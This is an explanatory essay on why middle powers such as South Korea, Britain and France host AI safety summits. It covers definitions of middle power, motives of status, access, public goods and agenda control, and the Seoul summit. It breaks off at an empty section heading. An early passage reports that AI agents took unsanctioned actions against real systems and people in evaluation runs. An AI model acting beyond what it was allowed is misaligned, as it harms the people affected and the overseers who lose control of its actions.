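# Why middle powers host AI safety summits and adopt the language of catastrophic risk

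## What is a middle power, and which states count as one in AI?

A middle power is a state with less power than a great power but more influence than a small state. The term comes from the study of international relations, where scholars have argued over it for some eighty years, and it has lately become common in discussions of artificial intelligence as well. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, yet neither government has hosted any of the main international summits on the dangers of those systems. States that, on the usual count, build no such systems have done so instead:

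- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 2023
- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024
- Paris, France, 2025
- New Delhi, India, 2026
- Geneva, Switzerland, due June 2027

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the most capable part of general-purpose AI, a wider class that includes less advanced models able to handle many kinds of task. Frontier models pose two main catastrophic risks. Someone might use a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that they could not have developed without it, or people might lose control of systems that nobody can reliably correct, interrupt or shut down. No catastrophe of either sort has happened, but smaller failures of control have. The paper cites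 a July 2026 account by the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, of nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Catastrophic-risk language is official wording that treats mass-casualty misuse or loss of control as a real danger.

### Four ways to define a middle power

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea of a middle power to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who sorted states into great, middle and small. The modern term came from Canadian and Australian officials. As the Second World War ended, they argued that states able to contribute to peace and economic stability deserved a recognised place in the new United Nations, above that of powerless states. They wanted representation on the Security Council and failed to get it, but the term stayed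 in use. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, think the concept has never fully overcome its origin as a bid for recognition.

Ranking states by capability, such as economic output, population or military strength, is the simplest way to identify middle powers, but the results don't match how scholars use the term. Canada and Australia, the two classic cases, generally come between eighth and fifteenth in such rankings, far above the middle of the world's 195 states. Russia, Brazil and Iran had the eleventh, twelfth and eighteenth largest economies in 2022, yet Robertson and Carr observe that scholars almost never call them middle powers, so the label must depend on something other than size. A state's rank also varies with the measure used. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans (2019), in *Middle Power Diplomacy*, gives the example of Norway, which was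 120th in the world by population, 28th by total output and third by output per head.

In 1993 the political scientists Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal proposed defining middle powers by what they do. Theirs became the most popular definition, and *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) sets it out as a set of preferences and a set of strategies. A middle power bases its foreign policy on good international citizenship, seeks multilateral agreements on global problems, and takes the initiative in managing crises. To do this, it concentrates its limited diplomatic resources on a few issues (niche diplomacy), contributes ideas and organising effort where it lacks material power, and builds coalitions with like-minded states.

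Hosting an AI summit fits that description almost perfectly, but critics including Adam Chapnick and John Ravenhill have long complained that the definition is circular. It identifies middle powers by their middle-power diplomacy, then defines that diplomacy as whatever middle powers practise. If they are right, saying that South Korea hosted a summit because it is a middle power explains nothing. Evans adds a practical difficulty. The Australian government dropped both the activism and the vocabulary under John Howard, from 1996 to 2007, but it would be odd to conclude that Australia stopped being a middle power during those years.

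Efstathopoulos gives three replies to critics. First, behaviour should supplement a measure of a state's position, and even some of the critics accept diplomatic skill as a useful starting point. Second, scholars can remove the model's specifically Western features and keep its core. Third, the same broad patterns have recurred since 1945, though changed conditions could one day make the model useless. Efstathopoulos also requires a middle power to secure some of the outcomes it wants. This requirement is probably more useful than the replies, because a state can now try to act as a middle power and fail to qualify. But it doesn't help the label explain why a state became active.

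Another approach is to count the states that call themselves middle powers. In 2013 Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia, which belonged to neither the G8 nor the group of large emerging economies then known as the BRICs, formed a club called MIKTA and embraced the middle-power identity. Self-description is good evidence of the role a government would like to play, so it helps explain motives. But it is an unstable way to classify states, because a government can change how it describes its country even when the country's size stays the same. Evans, in 2019, quoted the Australian politician Penny Wong as insisting that Australia was "better than middling". In 2026 Patrick quoted Wong, by then foreign minister, announcing "a new era of amplified middle power diplomacy".

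Andrew Carr, an Australian strategist, offered a fourth definition in 2014 and summarised it in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?* He defines a middle power as a state that can defend itself but has limited capacity to coerce others, and that can reshape particular parts of the international system but not its overall structure. Carr calls this ability to reshape parts of the system "systemic impact" and admits that the benchmark is imprecise. Because the definition includes results, applying it to AI means checking whether a summit host has changed any identifiable part of how the technology is governed, and a host could easily fail that test.

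### Traditional, emerging and small

Scholars first developed these definitions around rich Western states, but by the early 2000s they were also applying the term to Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. In *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, Jordaan (2003) kept the term but split these states into two groups. Traditional middle powers, such as Australia, Canada and Norway, are wealthy, stable and fairly equal societies that rose to prominence during the Cold War and have little influence over their own regions. Emerging middle powers, such as Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa, rose to prominence after the Cold War. They are recent and sometimes unstable democracies with high inequality and strong regional influence, and they belong to the "semi-periphery", between the rich core of the world economy and its poorest members.

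The two groups also act differently. Traditional middle powers are lukewarm about regional integration and answer demands for global reform with concessions. Emerging ones favour integration, often under their own leadership, and want some reform. Neither group wants to overturn the system. Jordaan takes a less flattering view of both than Evans does, arguing that they do relatively well out of the existing order and so have an interest in keeping it stable and making it look legitimate. In Jordaan's view, this interest largely explains the behaviour that passes for good citizenship.

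The lower boundary of the class is no clearer than the upper one. Thorhallsson reports that most studies in political science and economics call a state small if it has fewer than 10 or 15 million people, though some set the limit near one million. The Forum of Small States, an informal grouping at the United Nations, set its limit at 10 million (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2012). In practice, middle powers differ from smaller states in capacity. Evans doubts that many countries below middle size can maintain the network of diplomatic posts needed to follow an issue through.

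Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, proposes abandoning size as a criterion because half a century of attempts to define a small state has produced no agreement. Long would instead ask which state is weaker in a particular relationship, and in what respect. Mexico is not small, with 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy, but its relationship with the United States is very unequal. A handbook on the politics of small states, reviewed in The Round Table, adopts a similar working definition. This approach is appealing for AI because Britain and Singapore, despite their other differences, are both the weaker party in their relationships with the United States on frontier models.

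### Is the category worth keeping?

Carr tried to repair the concept of a middle power in 2014 but later decided that it was beyond repair. Robertson and Carr argue that, whichever definition scholars prefer, they have assumed since the 1940s that middle powers look beyond their own regions, work through multilateral bodies and are good international citizens. They checked these assumptions against the record of Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Turkey over two decades. All six call themselves middle powers and scholars widely accept the claim, so they should have been easy cases for the theory. The evidence was mixed in places, but the overall trend was away from all three behaviours. Australia narrowed its defence planning to its immediate region, Indonesia's president came to prefer bilateral deals, and Turkey began vetoing multilateral activity. Canada's government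 announced a return to the world stage but mostly avoided funding it.

They advise keeping the term for the years from about 1945 to 2015 and no longer applying it to the present, much as scholars stopped writing of "the Orient". They reject the harsher view that the term never had any value, but they also doubt that anyone can reform it. Their main example is Jordaan's distinction, which won some following, but in 2017 Jordaan concluded that the push for reform had failed. *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* (2026) adds to the case against the good-citizen assumption by describing middle powers that undermine democratic norms.

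People who use the term have mostly relaxed the definition but still focus on how states behave. Evans thinks an agreed list of middle powers is unattainable and unnecessary, because the useful idea is middle-power *diplomacy*, which means building coalitions to work on problems that no state can solve alone. A government can adopt or abandon this diplomacy without changing its rank. Patrick treats the category as relative and says it could include most of the other G20 members while the United States and China dominate. Higgott (2026), one of the three inventors of the behavioural definition, now concedes that middle powers were never as internationalist or virtuous as it implied, but keeps the word for states that hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue.

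Governments have ignored the advice to retire the term. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together in a speech at Davos. *The Strategic Awakening of Middle Powers* (Santoro, 2026) calls the speech a landmark. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) credits Carney with turning a descriptive label into a political doctrine, but notes that coordination fell short of the rhetoric within weeks. In a July post discussed in GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, the American defence official Elbridge Colby denied that these countries have a coherent basis for alignment. The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* dismisses a multilateral system of their own as unachievable for now. These doubts are about whether middle powers can act as a bloc, but a summit requires only a willing host and guests who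 attend.

Robertson and Carr make a strong case against using "middle power" to predict how a state will behave. Their evidence is much weaker against using the term for states that rank between the strongest and the weakest, as long as whoever uses it states the criterion.

### The narrower meaning in AI

The analyst Anton Leicht used the term "middle power" in 2025 for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues also define the term by position, but they drop the requirement of wealth, which would have excluded countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile that are drafting AI rules. Their "AI middle-power" is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model while a company is creating it, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models.

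A jurisdiction counts as having no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with 10^26 or more computing operations, according to published outside estimates. That threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, a Californian statute of 2025. Weight has no numerical test. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on economic size, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomatic agility, democracy and AI governance at home, and participation in AI governance abroad. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, but they were meant to show that the sample covers a wide range, and Schwab and colleagues set no minimum score.

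Schwab and colleagues sampled twenty jurisdictions: the European Union, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Peru, Chile, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Australia. They chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the absence of Norway or Indonesia means little. They then mapped the jurisdictions' AI rules and found that most are not legally binding.

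The numerical line measures computation rather than ability, so it would miss a developer that trained an excellent model with little computation. A fixed number will also become outdated as the frontier advances. The choice of number matters too. The European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number used here, and adopting that figure might move France from below the line to above it.

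Still, this definition has a clear advantage over the behavioural one for explaining why these states host summits. Whether a country has a frontier developer is a fact about its companies, so using it to define middle powers does not presuppose the diplomacy to be explained. The separation is incomplete, because participation in international AI governance counts towards the score for weight. The twenty states also include all five summit hosts, counting Switzerland. The older definitions would put most of the hosts in other categories. Evans ranks the United Kingdom, France and India as "major powers", a step above the middle, and Long mentions Switzerland as an example of a small state, which leaves only South Korea as a fairly safe case.

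### Where the definitions disagree

Canada clearly qualifies as a middle power by self-description, since its diplomats brought the term into use and its present government has revived it. But its conduct has made that status doubtful for decades. Robertson and Carr quote Nossal, another inventor of the behavioural definition, complaining in 1998 that Canada's niche diplomacy had become "pinchpenny diplomacy". In AI, Canada is a boundary case because the Canadian company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the 10^26 line.

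South Korea belongs to the G20 and to MIKTA, and its governments have called it a middle power since 2003, though they have not always meant the same thing by it. Robertson and Carr distinguish a globalist reading, in which South Korea is a pivot of the multilateral system, from a literal one, in which it occupies the space between China and the United States. It has acted cautiously. It supported Ukraine but sent no lethal weapons, and it joined only one of the two big Asia-Pacific trade agreements. In early 2023 its leaders raised the possibility of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty to acquire nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with good international citizenship. South Korea also doesn't fit neatly into Jordaan's scheme, because it became a democracy only in the late 1980s, like an emerging middle power, but is as rich as a traditional one. It clearly counts as a middle power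 under the AI definition, because it hosts no frontier developer.

Singapore calls itself small and has used that status to its diplomatic advantage. It helped found the Forum of Small States in 1992 and has chaired it ever since. The forum has 108 members, more than half of the United Nations, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. With about six million people, Singapore is small by the usual thresholds, though not by the strictest one. Evans would still count it as a middle power because it has more influence than its size suggests, but he expects others to disagree. Schwab and colleagues treat its size as irrelevant.

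The United Kingdom and France are hard to classify because they may be too powerful to count as middle powers. Both are former great powers with nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, and Patrick expects both to resist the label. Some lists from the 1980s included them, when only the United States and the Soviet Union ranked higher. In AI, France is a borderline case like Canada, because the models of the Paris company Mistral fall below the threshold for estimated computation.

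The United Kingdom is a harder case than its place on the list suggests, because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. The country meets the criterion of hosting no frontier developer only if one attributes those models to the parent company in California. That is defensible, since the parent controls the money and the releases. But Britain has legal authority over the laboratory's offices and staff that South Korea and India do not have over any frontier developer, so the criterion describes its position only roughly.

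Experts disagree most about India. Jordaan excluded it, along with China and Pakistan, as a nuclear power outside the West. Gabriele Abbondanza and Thomas Wilkins, whose work Robertson and Carr discuss, class it among the "awkward powers", states of middling strength that do not fit the Western idea of a middle power. Yet Efstathopoulos notes that scholars have linked India with the concept for two decades, and Higgott presents its habit of siding with Washington in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil as typical of the new middle powers. In AI, India is a middle power because no Indian company has trained a model above the line. But according to Patrick, India sees itself as a great power in waiting, so its government probably did not host the New Delhi summit out of attachment to a middle-power identity.

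## Why would a state without frontier AI want to host and convene?

The reason a middle power's government offered to host an AI summit has to lie in what it hoped to gain, because the label "middle power" does not explain the offer. Four motives are plausible. The government may have wanted higher standing among states whose opinion it values, or control over what the summit discussed and agreed. It may have wanted access to great powers and AI companies, along with something to bargain with. Or it may have wanted the summit's official aim, such as safer AI, and doubted that anyone else would provide it. A government can have all four motives at once, but each should lead it to behave somewhat differently.

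### Standing

Scholars call standing "status", and most of their research on it concerns great powers and war. *Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) extended the theory to smaller states. It uses the political scientist Jonathan Renshon's definition of status as a state's rank in a "status community". Status is positional, because a rank exists only in relation to other ranks. It is perceptual, because it consists of what people believe about a state, whatever the state's actual wealth or weapons. It is also social, because those beliefs must be shared across the community. Norway's status rises if governments in general come to regard it as a good mediator, but not if one foreign minister privately admires it. Seeking status therefore means trying to change what a group believes, which usually takes a conspicuous act.

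The scholar Erik Ringmar calls the group whose beliefs matter to a state its "circle of recognition". A smaller state usually has two such groups, the great powers and its peers. Psychology experiments suggest that people compare themselves with others who are similar but rank a little higher, and states seem to do the same. Neighbours are the obvious peer group, but others form around a shared self-image. Norway's peer group is roughly Canada, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, all rich democracies of small or medium size that like to be known for good works. Norway may compete with Fiji and Nepal to supply troops for UN missions, or with Qatar to provide humanitarian relief, but the rivalry that matters to it is with this group.

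Wohlforth and colleagues think that smaller states feel more insecure about status than established great powers do, because other governments can overlook a small state but have to take a great power into account. A small state also has few other resources, so status may be "the only game in town". This is plausible, but they assert it more than they test it, and they acknowledge that states satisfied with their rank behave differently from states trying to raise it.

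A state that wants more status can pursue it in three ways. The scheme comes from social identity theory, a branch of psychology concerned with group membership, and Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko adapted it to states:

- **Mobility** means adopting the values and practices of higher-ranked states in order to join them. A small state might take on duties in keeping international order that people associate with middle powers.
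- **Competition** means outdoing rivals on a measure they already care about, such as foreign aid, fighter jets or sport.
- **Creativity** means promoting a new measure on which the state does well. Norway does better if people rank donors by aid as a share of national income than if they rank them by total aid.

Scholars disagree about how well findings on individuals apply to governments, but the scheme fits AI quite well. A country with no frontier developer has little hope of competing with the United States on capability. It can copy Britain and the United States by founding an AI safety institute, or it can try to make responsible handling of AI something states get credit for.

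A state can claim that being good matters more than being strong. Wohlforth and colleagues call this seeking status through moral authority, and they describe three ways to do it: acting on a general principle such as humanitarianism, helping to maintain the international order, or supporting the leading power in that order. Norway did all three when it sent a field hospital to the Korean War. In Libya in 2011, Norwegian pilots dropped bombs, which Washington found very useful, but the bombing was not a humanitarian act, despite the humanitarian wording of the UN mandate. Similarly, an AI summit host that warns of catastrophe is acting on principle and supplying a forum that the international order lacks, but whether it pleases Washington depends on who governs the United States.

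If standing is the motive, a government should prefer projects that others will notice, care about the rank of attendees, watch what its peers do, and try to attach its name to the result. Wohlforth and colleagues say that states competing in goodness like to bring "trademarked" concepts to international meetings. The Bletchley Declaration, signed at the 2023 summit, fits that description, but diplomats name so many documents after places that the name alone is weak evidence of this motive.

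### The Norwegian case

Norwegians were thinking about status before they had an independent state. In the 1890s, when Norway was still in a union with Sweden, the poet Bjørnstjerne Bjørnson argued that having no power gave a nation a special status. A few years later Halvdan Koht, a peace activist and later foreign minister, added that others could trust a small state's calls for change because it was not seeking power for itself. Both hoped to change the criteria by which states ranked one another, an early example of creativity. Norwegians also had some luck in 1895, when Alfred Nobel, a Swede, decided that a committee chosen by the Norwegian parliament should award his peace prize, though nobody knows exactly why.

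During the Cold War, Norway gave development aid, opposed NATO membership for Franco's Spain and protested against apartheid. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that altruism explains these actions much better than status does, because Norwegians at the time did not explicitly link peace work to their country's status.

That changed around 1990. Jan Egeland, then a young scholar and later a diplomat, had argued that a small state could take moral positions that the United States could not, because American interests were too widespread and tangled. Norway's government adopted this idea as a "policy of involvement" and sent mediators to the Middle East, the Balkans, Sudan and Sri Lanka. In 1993 Johan Jørgen Holst of Norway shook hands with Bill Clinton, Yasser Arafat and Yitzhak Rabin on the White House lawn. Norwegian foreign ministers soon noticed how they benefited from this work. Jan Petersen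 had criticised the policy before taking office in 2001. According to a newspaper account, he then met the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, who wanted to begin with Sri Lanka, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, asked about it too. By 2002 Petersen was telling a seminar that "peace processes make us interesting" and "we need a few products like that".

Knut Vollebæk, Norway's foreign minister in the 1990s, recalled that US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked for Norwegian help in Haiti. He said he had no great wish to get involved but thought it unwise to refuse, and found that helping made it possible to raise other subjects, including salmon, with the Americans later.

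Norway also gained public recognition. In 2011 Barack Obama said that it "punches above its weight", but he said the same of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines. As Wohlforth and colleagues point out, small states cannot all punch above their weight. According to *A Historical View on the Nordic “Peace Brand”*, the Norwegian government spent more than half a billion kroner in 2016 on peace processes in which it acted as a third party. Norway's peers noticed its success. That October two scholars, Peter Wallensteen and Isak Svensson, urged Sweden's foreign minister to return the country to peacemaking and make it more like Norway. Their request is what we would expect if status is positional, but they justified it by the rising number of armed conflicts, so it fits a concern for peace equally well.

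### Did Norway want status for its own sake?

Wohlforth and colleagues say that Norway pursued status at least partly for its own sake. They find it hard to identify what influence Norway gained from its efforts, and they report cases in which it pursued status without even seeking a seat at the table. In *Today's Status Seekers*, an article from NUPI, the Norwegian institute where three of the four worked, co-author Benjamin de Carvalho says that foreign minister Børge Brende got Norway into the Geneva talks on Syria, where it had nothing to say, and that being "in" was what mattered. Another co-author, Halvard Leira, compares such states to a teenager who would rather sit at the adults' table with nothing to contribute than go back to the children's.

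The Norwegian record is good evidence that ministers valued status as a means, but weaker evidence that they valued it as an end. A government that failed to gain influence may still have wanted it, and Petersen and Vollebæk both talked mostly about gaining access. Wohlforth and colleagues treat costly effort as evidence that status mattered in itself, yet they also describe the cost of Norway's peace work as negligible. The unit that the foreign ministry set up for it in 2004 had about ten employees and a yearly budget of 75 million dollars, which is not much for such a rich country.

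Wohlforth and colleagues raise further doubts themselves. Some scholars define status by the deference that others show, and there is little sign that anyone defers to Norway. Kenya and Ethiopia have both broken off diplomatic relations with it. Norway also has the world's 23rd-largest economy and only its 115th-largest population, so it is wealthy enough that it would be strange if it did *not* exceed expectations based on size. And the image of a peace nation may have mattered more to Norwegians' view of themselves than to their rank abroad, in which case the main audience was at home. Wohlforth and colleagues had already studied Norway and knew when they chose it that it would suit the theory, so the case illustrates how status-seeking works but does not test whether other states do it.

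The conditions that Norway benefited from may also have passed. The Flemish Peace Institute's *Peace in foreign policy* (2024) reports that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has strongly affected the foreign policies of the so-called peace nations, a group that usually includes Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Higgott observes that great powers, above all the United States, now have little patience with moralising "do-gooders" and expect their smaller allies to support them rather than offer alternative policies.

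### Access and bargaining power

Vollebæk's story about Haiti is about how a smaller state gains access to a great power. It does something the great power needs done, and can then raise its own concerns. Evans (2012), in *No Power?*, gives a similar account of the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States wanted the treaty, but its secretary of state, James Baker, told Evans that somebody else had to lead, somebody who "wouldn't frighten the horses". Evans concludes that Washington and Beijing listen to Australia more when it can deliver something they need. As a former minister, he has reason to remember the episode fondly, but the reasoning is sound, because some proposals attract less suspicion when they come from a weaker state.

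This motive can also take a more defensive form. Evans argued that Australia should want a seat on the UN Security Council because it has to implement the Council's sanctions whether or not it helped decide them. Mark Carney put it more bluntly at Davos, in a line Higgott quotes: "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." The same reasoning applies to countries whose citizens and businesses will depend on AI models built elsewhere. Their governments rarely get to question the heads of AI companies as a group, and a summit gives them a chance to do so.

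A host that wants access can be expected to invite the most powerful guests it can get, avoid embarrassing them in the final text, and use the days around the summit for private meetings and investment deals. It needs publicity less than a host that wants standing does. If a government would be just as happy with a productive meeting that no newspaper reported, access explains its behaviour better than standing. The two motives are hard to separate in practice because, as de Carvalho says, states can partly convert status into other things they want.

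### Providing a public good

A lower risk of AI catastrophe would be a public good. Every state would benefit, including those that did nothing to provide it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A government may still contribute if it cares enough about the result, and convening a meeting is one of the few ways a state with no frontier developer to regulate can do so.

Evans calls this behaviour "good international citizenship" and counts it as a national interest, alongside security and prosperity. A country that helps with a neighbour's problem today can expect help with its own tomorrow, and a country known for taking principled positions finds its other business easier. These benefits are a sensible way to justify good citizenship to taxpayers, but they make the motive harder to detect, because a government that does good for its reputation is also seeking standing.

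Research on norms offers a better way to separate them. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe three stages in its spread. First, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to accept a new standard. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross and persuaded commanders to treat medical staff as neutral rather than as spoils of war. Once enough states agree, the norm "cascades" and others adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home. Finally, people take it for granted, though many norms never get past the first stage.

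Motives for supporting a norm change as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain the early campaigners without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. States that join later, during the cascade, do so for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Applied to AI summits, this suggests that a government that spoke of catastrophe before this was common is more likely to have meant it than one that repeated the wording a year later. But most of the early campaigners in Finnemore and Sikkink's examples are private people and campaign groups, and a government that takes up a cause early may simply have seen an opportunity.

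They also suggest that states which feel insecure about their international status will embrace new norms most eagerly. They cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan has been more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because Japan is less sure of its position as a political leader. This is a hypothesis for later research, and a useful one because comparing states could prove it wrong.

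The theory is less encouraging about what a host can achieve. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely takes off before about a third of the world's states accept it. The campaign against landmines reached that point in May 1997, with 60 states, and 124 had backed the treaty by December. But some states are "critical", meaning that the norm's purpose fails without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced the weapons, though the ban spread even without the United States. AI is a harder case because a country with no frontier developer has no dangerous model to give up, whereas every country that gives up landmines removes some danger on its own. Sixty countries without frontier developers could agree on a safety standard without changing how anyone trains frontier models.

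### Choosing a niche

Some governments specialise in promoting norms. *Norm Entrepreneurs* (Ingebritsen, 2002) describes the Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent states that deliberately promote norms on the environment, conflict resolution and aid, and calls their influence "social power". *Scandinavia in World Politics* (Ingebritsen, 2006) adds that Norway has developed its own diplomatic niche.

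Niche diplomacy means concentrating limited resources on a few issues. It can serve any of the four motives, so a state's use of it does not reveal which motive the state has. In *Australia's Middle Power Diplomacy*, Evans lists what makes it work: a practical opportunity, enough diplomatic staff and stamina, the imagination to see what others have missed, and credibility. Advanced AI provided such an opportunity in 2023 because no existing forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems.

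In *Niche Diplomacy*, Cooper (1997) links the opening of niches to the end of the Cold War, when the rigid hierarchy under two superpowers began to loosen. States other than the two that dominate AI have hosted all the main AI summits, although Cooper's reasoning suggests that such dominance should leave few niches. One likely reason is that neither dominant country would be comfortable as the other's guest on this subject, so their rivalry creates demand for hosts from third countries.

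### What a summit host controls

The remaining motive is control of the agenda. A state that cannot outspend or outvote others can still decide which problems they discuss for two days. The value of this control depends on the powers that come with hosting, which Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* shortly before the Paris summit. No treaty or charter sets out these powers, and the host holds them mainly because nobody has assigned them to anyone else.

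| Decision | How hosts have used it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Britain invited 27 countries, China among them, and the European Union to Bletchley, then admitted only some of them to the leaders' session. Seoul kept the same list. France planned for more than 90 countries. | Guests can decline or send a junior official. |
| What they discuss | Britain concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. France added subjects such as the future of work and culture. | The next host can change the subject. |
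| Who prepares the meeting | The host's own officials do most of the work, because the series has no permanent secretariat. | Each new host may lack its predecessor's records and expertise. |
| What comes out of it | The host decides which declarations and commitments to aim for. | States and companies choose whether to sign. |

The host's choice of guests probably matters most, because it affects the wording of any agreement before drafting begins. A small group can agree on something specific but looks like a club of the rich, while a larger one looks fairer but tends to produce vaguer texts. A personal commitment from the host's leader also helps, because the leader's negotiators, known as sherpas, can use the prominent occasion to press other governments and companies for promises.

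Hosts can also share these powers, as South Korea and Britain did in 2024. Joint hosting splits the expense and provides some continuity, but the partners can deadlock if they disagree.

Velasco and colleagues know the procedure well. One of them, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and was one of its chief negotiators for Seoul. This involvement also means they are not neutral judges of how well the summits went. Several of his co-authors also have a stake in that question, including two from Google DeepMind.

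Velasco and colleagues worry that every host pulls the summit series towards its own national priorities, and they propose to limit that freedom. A core group of countries would choose hosts from among its members two years ahead, and a committee drawn from the group would set the agenda on advanced AI. Three consecutive hosts would plan together. The provisional list of sixteen members includes Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates but leaves out Switzerland, the host for 2027. They acknowledge that under this plan leaders may lose interest if they cannot shape the event to suit themselves. If that is right, leaders do not host only for the public good, since a government that cared only about safer AI would welcome a committee that kept the subject on the agenda.

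A host that wants control should focus on the guest list and the text, including passages unlikely to get press coverage. It should be willing to give up a famous guest in exchange for a stronger paragraph, and avoid handing its powers to a secretariat.

### What hosting costs

Velasco and colleagues give no figures for the cost of hosting, but they say a host must organise a complicated event quickly, and that governments differ greatly in money, contacts and knowledge of advanced AI. They also warn that holding a summit about every six months can strain the administrative support behind the series, especially without a permanent secretariat. They suggest pairing a richer host with a poorer one, partly because poorer countries would find it harder to host at all.

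The political risks may be larger than the financial cost. If an important leader stays away or refuses to sign, the host has publicly failed to persuade them and shown that it lacks the standing it hoped to gain. The host also has to decide whom to leave out. But the expense ends with the summit, and hosting does not oblige a government to regulate any company or fund any research. A government could easily decide that hosting is worthwhile without having a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

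### What would count against standing as the motive?

Almost any act can look like status-seeking in hindsight. The three strategies for gaining status are copying higher-ranked states, outdoing peers, and doing something different from both, which leaves little out. The explanation is just as flexible about whose esteem a state wants. If Washington applauds a summit, the host wanted Washington's esteem, and if Washington objects, the host wanted to impress its peers. Wohlforth and colleagues use the second explanation for Sweden, whose active neutrality in the Cold War may have earned it more credit among similar states than it lost with the great powers. They may be right about Sweden, but status-seeking can't be tested as an explanation if it fits both approval and objection.

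The claim that a government hosts a summit to gain standing can be tested if it specifies in advance whose opinion the government cares about and what would impress them. It would be evidence against this explanation if the government put as much effort into work that audience would never hear about as it put into the summit, or if it carried on after the audience had turned against the subject. Higgott's remark about American impatience makes the second test practical, because we would expect a state that warned of AI catastrophe mainly to please Washington to stop once Washington tired of the warnings.

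Because status is relative, hosting should also bring less of it as more states host. The fifth summit confers less distinction than the first, so bids from status-seekers should become rarer or more inventive. A desire for status would not easily explain a host that willingly helped its closest rival take over or let it have the credit. Switzerland's decision to host in 2027 looks slightly awkward on this view. The Swiss have long specialised in acting as a third party and may be defending that position, but this explanation needs evidence that Swiss officials saw it that way, because otherwise it shows only that the theory is easily adjusted to fit awkward cases.

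Testing whether insecure states are keener to host requires comparing hosts with similar countries that never offered, using a measure of insecurity that doesn't depend on hosting. If secure states volunteer just as often, Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis is wrong for this case.

Norwegian ministers openly admitted that peace work raised their country's profile, and there is no reason to doubt them. But most governments would rather not be seen wanting admiration, so officials' silence about status is little evidence that their government wasn't seeking it. That weakens the conclusion that altruism drove Norway during the Cold War, which rests partly on the fact that nobody talked about status at the time. Papers written inside a ministry before it decided to bid to host a summit would be better evidence of its motives than speeches given at the summit.

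## Why did South Korea co-host the 2024 Seoul summit?

Public sources suggest that South Korea's government wanted to be recognized as a leading AI country and to help write rules that its companies could accept. They contain much less evidence that it feared what frontier models might do. These sources are mainly announcements, speeches and press briefings, not internal papers. They are still fairly useful because the science ministry described its aims within a week of accepting the role, and President Yoon Suk Yeol had been giving speeches about digital rules for more than a year before that.

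### How Seoul got the job

Britain named the next two hosts on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit after a year. It is unclear from the announcement whether Britain asked South Korea to co-host or South Korea volunteered.

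The two future hosts gave different reasons for taking part. A French spokesperson welcomed joint work on the risks that some frontier models could cause. The Korean spokesperson said that Korea was a world leader in technologies like AI and recognised the importance of cooperating to design, use and govern them safely. The Korean spokesperson mentioned technological rank first, and officials in Seoul kept doing so. Still, a sentence in another government's press release is weak evidence, and France later took the series further from frontier risk than Korea did.

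South Korea's role was small at first. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the science ministry's account published a week after Bletchley, describes a teleconference to review progress since the first summit and discuss the agenda of "the second summit", which then meant the French one. By April 2024 the plan had grown into a two-day AI Seoul Summit, with ministers meeting in person. It is unclear which government pushed for the larger event, but the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, was already calling it "the next AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, so he at least seems not to have wanted to keep it small.

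South Korea's decision to co-host reveals little about its motives, because it initially agreed only to share the hosting of a video call. A government could do that for almost any reason, or for no strong reason. South Korea's actions in the role over the next six months are better evidence.

### What Britain gained

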